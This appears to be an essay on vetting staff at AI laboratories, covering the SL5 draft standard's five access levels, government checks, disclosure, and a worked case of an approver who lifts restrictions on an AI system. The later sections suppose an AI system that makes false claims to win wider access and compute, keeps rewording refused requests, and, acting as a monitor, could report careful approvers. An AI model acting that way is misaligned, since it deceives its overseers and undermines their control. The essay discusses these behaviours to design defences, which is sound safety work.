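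Congress could make a narrower change that lets a laboratory withhold the names of sources and the methods of an investigation, as long as it tells the person the main facts against them. An arbitrator with access to the whole file could hear appeals. The exemption could cover only people who, acting alone, can copy model weights or switch off monitoring. A broad definition, such as anyone who works on advanced AI, would remove protections from thousands of employees who pose little risk. The exemption could also expire after a few years unless laboratories published how many people they had rejected and how many appeals had succeeded.

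Congress does not seem close to passing any such exemption. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who will control both houses in January 2027, are reworking the FRONTIER Act bill to override only state AI laws that are less strict than its own rules. California's investigative-reporting law is a general privacy law, so the bill might not affect it. A laboratory can reduce its need for an exemption by requiring two people to approve any copying of weights, and none of these employment laws prevents that.

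## The SL5 proposal for tiered vetting at AI laboratories

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026) proposes a vetting scheme that an AI company could run without a government's powers. Thiergart and colleagues, a group of engineers and security strategists, designed the scheme mainly to stop foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI models. It would put every job at the company into one of five levels, with deeper checks and closer monitoring for people with more sensitive access.

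### What Security Level 5 means

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND researchers proposed in their 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the researchers mapped 38 ways to attack an AI company and estimated how feasible each was. A company at Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, while one at Level 5 could plausibly stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

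According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no AI company had reached Level 3 by July 2025, though some may have since. But the Institute for Security and Technology writes that current best practice falls short of Level 5, and that companies will probably not reach it before AI systems can automate AI research.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Such an opponent could give an applicant a convincing false past, or pay off a recruit's debts before anyone checked them. It could also wait years after the person was hired before asking for anything.

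The nonprofit behind the draft does not expect companies to meet this standard today. Its stated mission is for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach Level 5 within six months of choosing to (SL5 Task Force, 2026). The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, but according to the draft, being listed does not mean endorsement. The listing also does not show that either company uses the five staff levels.

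### The five staff levels

Under the draft, a laboratory would keep the weights of its most capable models in hardened rooms called Red Zones, on systems with no connection to outside networks. It would assign each job a level based on access to these models and to security-critical infrastructure, and review the level every year.

| Level | Access | Vetting | Monitoring | Added obligations | Rescreening |
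|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic company systems | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring | Every 18 months |
| 2 | More than level 1 | Disclosure form | As level 1 | As level 1 | Between levels 1 and 5 |
| 3 | More than level 2 | Disclosure form | Increases with level | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Between levels 1 and 5 |
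| 4 | Red Zones only with an escort | Form plus verified interviews with the person and referees | Increases with level | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval | Between levels 1 and 5 |
| 5 | Custody of model weights; Red Zones without an escort | As level 4 | Intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

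Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact definitions, the thresholds for raising an alarm and the criteria for accepting or rejecting someone to a separate document, the *Sensitivity Levels Framework* of November 2025.

Under the proposal, everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire but limited to sources that a private company may lawfully consult. This is a heavy demand at level 1, which covers ordinary corporate access, and it would create a large store of sensitive information about people who could do little harm to the models. A laboratory could reduce the danger of holding this information by using a much shorter form for the lowest levels.

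The rescreening intervals vary less between levels than the rest of the scheme does. If a problem began at a random moment, the laboratory would rescreen the person an average of six and a half months later at level 5 and nine months later at level 1. It would also rescreen anyone who moved to a higher level or whose monitoring raised a serious concern.

Two rules limit what a level 5 custodian can do alone. Two people must authorize any operation on model weights, and at least one must be a custodian. The laboratory could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key, so that neither person's half works without the other's. The draft also requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Visitors and level 4 staff need a custodian beside them throughout, and the laboratory logs what they do.

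Keeping two custodians in one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A laboratory that wanted to minimize the number of people near its weights would therefore have to limit the room's opening hours or accept a larger group of custodians.

### Government vetting or company vetting

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a web version of the screening rule, sets out two ways to vet people at the highest levels. Under a formal partnership, government investigators and adjudicators would vet them, as they do for security clearances. Without a partnership, the company would run the five-level scheme itself, ideally with information from the government. The task force expects the partnership to give the strongest assurance but says that this option may need new legal authority.

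The first uncertainty listed in *Open Questions* is whether private vetting can ever be sufficient for Level 5, and the proposal invites evidence from organizations that have tried either approach. There is good reason for doubt, because a company can't search intelligence files and depends on the government for clues like the one that exposed Ana Montes.

Government vetting has failed too, though. It cleared Montes and most of the other spies in Herbig's study. Adjudicators with more information may make better decisions, but nobody has compared the two approaches on similar staff.

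A laboratory would also need to start vetting its likely custodians well before it decides to move to Level 5. Vetting for a high-risk federal post takes about five months on average, so a laboratory that applied only after deciding would spend most of its six months waiting, and might wait longer if hundreds of its staff applied at once.

Formal clearances would also exclude most researchers who are not American citizens. *AI Security Priorities* describes an alternative in which the government runs selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Khawam and Schnabel's approach of judging contacts and conduct would suit these checks well. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen foreign staff and overseas offices to an equivalent standard, or how far a company may monitor people in California and Illinois, where privacy laws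 are strict.

The company route has a further weakness because the company's own chief security officer certifies its secure rooms. The SL5 proposal questions whether such certification gives meaningful assurance. The same doubt applies to vetting, since a security chief who reports to the chief executive may be reluctant to reject an engineer whom a founder favours. An outside auditor could check a sample of the vetting decisions.

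Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would include personnel security along with hardware, software and buildings. The program might pay for investigators that a single company could not afford, but someone would still have to decide whether the government or the company makes the final judgment about a person.

### The vetting help in Memorandum 11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The Commerce Department issued its order on Anthropic's models a week later. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the heads of American intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with willing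 companies to help protect the country's most advanced AI.

The deadline fell on October 3. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, alongside threat intelligence, joint security tests and protection for data centres, so an agency could meet its obligation without vetting anyone. The provision doesn't require agencies to announce the partnerships, so a company could be getting vetting help without the public knowing.

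An agency could help with vetting by training a company's investigators, checking names against its files or sponsoring full clearances. Checking names would probably help most, because it would give the company information it can't lawfully obtain itself. But if the agency returned a warning without reasons, the company would have to either ignore it or remove someone who could not respond to it. The agency and the company should agree in advance how much of the evidence the employee may see.

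The memorandum can't solve the legal problem that the SL5 Task Force identified, because it requires agencies to act within existing law. Participation could also give the government influence over a company's staff. Another provision requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this provision as aimed at firms that limit how the government uses their technology. A company in a dispute over such limits might hesitate to let the government judge its researchers.

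### How experts ranked government checks

*AI Security Priorities* offers some evidence of how specialists compare vetting with other measures. Its authors collected ideas by interviewing senior experts, then asked 14 people from industry, government and civil society to score each idea's importance. Seven more experts judged how difficult each idea would be to carry out. The authors then ranked the ideas by cost-effectiveness, using these two ratings and the amount of work already under way.

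Adapting government background checks for private-sector staff in sensitive roles ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The top three for importance were, in order, a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, sharing information about threats and incidents, and frameworks for AI agents' permissions.

Other measures scored higher for importance, so the experts must have thought government checks were relatively easy to adapt, neglected, or both. They may have underestimated how hard adapting them would be. The government already has a large backlog of investigations, and the SL5 Task Force thinks a partnership may require new legislation.

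The ranking reflects the opinions of 14 people, and another 14 could easily have ordered the middle of the list differently. Some of the authors also have commercial interests that could lead them to favour audits and controls on AI agents over background checks. Three work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and another co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. To manage the conflict, RAND had independent reviewers check the method and recommendations for signs of bias.

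The third-ranked idea, a good permission framework, is especially relevant to approvers. Under such a framework, an AI agent requests one narrow right at a time, and the laboratory can audit each grant. A misled approver would then give away less with each mistake. A laboratory with limited money might reasonably narrow its agents' permissions before paying for deeper investigations of staff.

The chapter on background checks also acknowledges that overly restrictive screening can slow research, deter talented people and leave a company dependent on one person. A laboratory could watch for that dependence by listing every task that only one cleared employee can perform.

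### What companies could disclose

Outsiders can't judge a vetting scheme that a company keeps entirely secret. Delaney and colleagues suggest what a company could report when it uses powerful models internally. Their template fits laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The state laws let companies decide most of the details. The European code is more specific about insiders, since it requires companies that sign it to guard against sabotage by both people and models.

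The template would have a company describe its background checks for high-risk jobs and how it handles worrying behaviour. The company would report security violations, even if nobody meant harm. It would also give the approximate number of people at each level of access and the number who can use versions of a model without the usual safety filters. If employment law allows, it would add the number of people flagged during the period.

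Delaney and colleagues want most of this to go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a published account of the defences could help a malicious insider. Confidentiality would also protect staff. If a company said it had flagged one of its nine weight custodians, colleagues might quickly work out who it was.

The SL5 proposal treats a low number of flagged people as evidence of safety if the vetting is thorough. The number alone does not show whether a company has trustworthy staff or checks that miss problems, just as the FBI's low refusal rate for biologists did not show whether its criteria worked.

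Their proposals for AI systems that monitor other AI systems include a better measure. Companies would report what fraction of known bad behaviour a monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. A company could use planted requests to produce similar figures for its human approvers. Regulators could then measure directly how well approvers exercise their authority, instead of relying on a description of the forms approvers filled in.

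### One approver, from hiring to return

Suppose a laboratory has an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments in a sealed computing environment. A newly hired approver can lift some of the system's restrictions, for example by letting it read a shared code library or use more chips. The SL5 draft covers parts of what should happen next. The last column below lists what a laboratory would have to add, including several measures borrowed from the nuclear programs.

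| Step | In the SL5 draft | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the level | Every job gets a level, based on access | Power to lift restrictions counts as much as custody of weights |
| Entry checks | Disclosure form; verified interviews at levels 4 and 5 | Approver judges 20 invented requests before talking to the AI system |
| Work before vetting ends | Extra controls on provisional access | Two provisional approvers may not decide together |
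| Approving requests | Two people authorize critical operations on protected models | The rule covers lifting restrictions, and the second approver sees only a written request |
| Monitoring | Logs and alerts that become more intensive at higher levels | Reviewers audit a sample of approved requests |
| Raising a concern | Security, legal and personnel staff coordinate | One named person must decide what to do |
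| Temporary removal | Suspension of access when signs of risk emerge | Full pay, written reasons and a freeze on the AI's new permissions |
| Independent review | No appeal in the draft's personnel rules | An outside arbitrator, with the main evidence open to the approver |
| Return | New screening after a serious alert | Reviewers check every approval for three months |

The first addition matters because the draft reserves level 5 for people who look after model weights. An approver who can't copy a model might receive a lower level, even though one of their decisions could give an AI system access to the systems that protect it. The draft's reference to security-critical infrastructure does allow a laboratory to assign such an approver to level 5.

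Suppose the approver passes the entry checks and grants 12 of the first 40 requests. Three months later, the approver is granting 31 out of 40. Reviewers who have never talked to the AI system read those 31 and would have refused nine. The increase probably isn't due to the AI system writing better requests, because that should have raised other approvers' rates too, and those have barely changed.

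The person in charge of insider risk therefore suspends the approver's authority over that AI system and explains why in writing. The approver keeps the job and the pay. The laboratory also withdraws the nine disputed permissions until someone examines them, because suspending the approver alone would let the AI system keep them.

An arbitrator from outside the company then reviews the requests and the AI system's messages. They contain a repeated claim that certain experiments would fail without wider access. The laboratory's records show that two of those experiments had already finished without it. The approver had not known this. After seeing the records, the approver agrees that six of the nine requests should have been refused, but defends the other three.

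The arbitrator finds that the approver broke no rule and recommends a return to duty. The laboratory corrects or replaces the AI system before letting it send requests to anyone. When the approver returns, reviewers check each approval for three months, and the personnel file records the episode as a fault in the AI system.

If the messages had contained no false claims and the approver had given good reasons for all nine decisions, the laboratory should have restored the approver's authority and perhaps changed its policy. If the approver had secretly agreed with someone outside the company to loosen the restrictions, the laboratory would have had grounds for dismissal. The approval rate is the same in both of these cases as in the actual one, so reviewers would have to distinguish them by looking at the messages, the records and the approver's reasons.

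This process would take up reviewers' time even when the decisions were sound, and some approvers might refuse useful requests to avoid attention. The laboratory could discourage such refusals by auditing a sample of them too.

### Persuasion by the AI system itself

Vetting under the SL5 scheme would do little about an AI system that influences an approver. The entry checks may take place before the approver has ever spoken to the system. Rules on foreign contacts, travel and second jobs do not cover conversations with the company's own model. The next scheduled screening could be a year away, and a form modelled on the government's would have no obvious place to report a change of opinion about an AI system.

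The draft's monitoring rules are more promising, because custodians work under intensive monitoring on isolated systems, and a laboratory might already record much of what an AI system writes to them. But someone would have to search those records for false claims and attempts to pressure custodians, and software built to catch theft would look for unusual file transfers instead.

Thiergart and colleagues require screening to protect models, but not people, from manipulation. Before outside data reaches an AI system, software must check it for content meant to corrupt or mislead the model, and people review whatever the software flags or cannot judge. A laboratory could apply a similar check to what its models write to approvers. They warn that even the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers, so the laboratory should expect this check to miss subtle manipulation too.

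Two-person approval would help, though less than it might seem, because an argument that persuades one approver is more likely to persuade the other. Suppose an AI system can persuade each approver to grant 20 percent of its improper requests. If the approvers' mistakes were independent, both would approve 4 percent of the requests. But if a quarter of the requests would persuade 65 percent of approvers and the rest only 5 percent, both would approve about 11 percent, even though each would still grant 20 percent on average.

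Showing the second approver only a plain written request could weaken this effect. If the strongest requests then persuaded the second approver 20 percent of the time instead of 65, both would agree to about 3 percent. These rates are invented. Even so, an AI system that made 30 such requests would have about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming each attempt was independent. The laboratory should therefore count refusals and stop a system that keeps rewording the same request.

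The draft protects better where it does not depend on anyone's judgment. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physically slow connection out of the systems that hold model weights, so that copying a model would take too long even if other defences failed. They have not yet chosen a speed, but at 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte of weights would take almost 116 days to copy out. An AI system that had persuaded both approvers would still face this limit, because changing it would mean altering the equipment.

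This is why the paper can reasonably claim that defences against states and against misaligned AI overlap. The overlap is greatest for stealing weights and smaller for an AI system trying to get more computing power, weaker tests or influence over the next model's training, because approvers grant these in ordinary research and a slow connection would not prevent them. The paper's main example is a laboratory close to fully automated AI research, where approvers would depend heavily on AI systems to explain what those systems are doing.

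A laboratory could make matters worse by monitoring approvers with the same AI system whose requests they review. If the system is meant to flag unusual decisions, it could report approvers who often refuse its requests and ignore those who usually grant them. The security team might then suspend its most careful people. Delaney and colleagues recommend that a company assess the capability and trustworthiness of any AI model that helps run the controls on AI. For approvers, a laboratory could go further and bar any AI system from taking part in vetting, monitoring or reviewing the people who decide its permissions.
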